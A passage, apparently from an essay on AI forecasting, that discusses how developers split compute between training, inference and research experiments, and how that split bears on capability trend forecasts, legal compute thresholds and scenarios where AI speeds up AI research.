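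Economic theory offers one way to predict how developers divide compute between training and serving. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that if ten times the training compute lets a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the inference compute, the developer minimises its costs by spending equally on both. More generally, if ten times the training compute reduces inference compute by a factor of 10^k, the developer should spend k times as much on training as on inference. Ord estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning replaces three times the thinking, which makes k about 0.5 and implies spending half as much on reinforcement learning as on serving. This is a weak guide to a company's total compute spending because it leaves out experiments, and the actual shares vary widely between companies and from year to year.

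Fitting a trend directly to capability doesn't require data on compute budgets. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many tests by placing model capability and test difficulty on a single scale. Their method doesn't assume how capability depends on time or training compute. If better algorithms, longer thinking or synthetic data improve scores, they raise the measured capability, whichever compute budget they fall under.

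Such a trend can still fail when training methods change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress accelerated in April 2024. A forecast that extrapolated the earlier trend of 8 points a year would therefore have been about 12 points too low by December 2025, roughly the gap between o1 and Gemini 3 Pro. A forecaster who knew in late 2024 that reasoning training worked and used very little compute would have had good reason to expect faster progress.

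Knowing the split was less helpful for predicting a slowdown. From January to May 2026, the best open models were about 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's index, which suggests that the leading models were improving by around 24 points a year. This rough conversion shows no sign of slower progress when reasoning training should have been running out of easy growth.

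Forecasts of individual training runs do need the split, as Dean's estimate for early 2026 shows. Forecasts of whether models will cross a legal threshold need it too, because a company can increase its R&D compute without training any model above 10^26 FLOP.

The split matters most in scenarios where AI speeds up AI research. Dean keeps the compute for running AI researchers at 6% throughout 2027 because running more of them would leave too little compute for their experiments. In late 2027, the forecast has 600,000 copies of the model sharing an experiment budget of about 5 million H100 equivalents, or roughly nine each. Taking chips from experiments to run twice as many copies at the same speed would cut each copy's share to about four. Whether that would speed up or slow down research depends on how much the researchers can achieve without experiments, so it can't be determined from total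 R&D compute.
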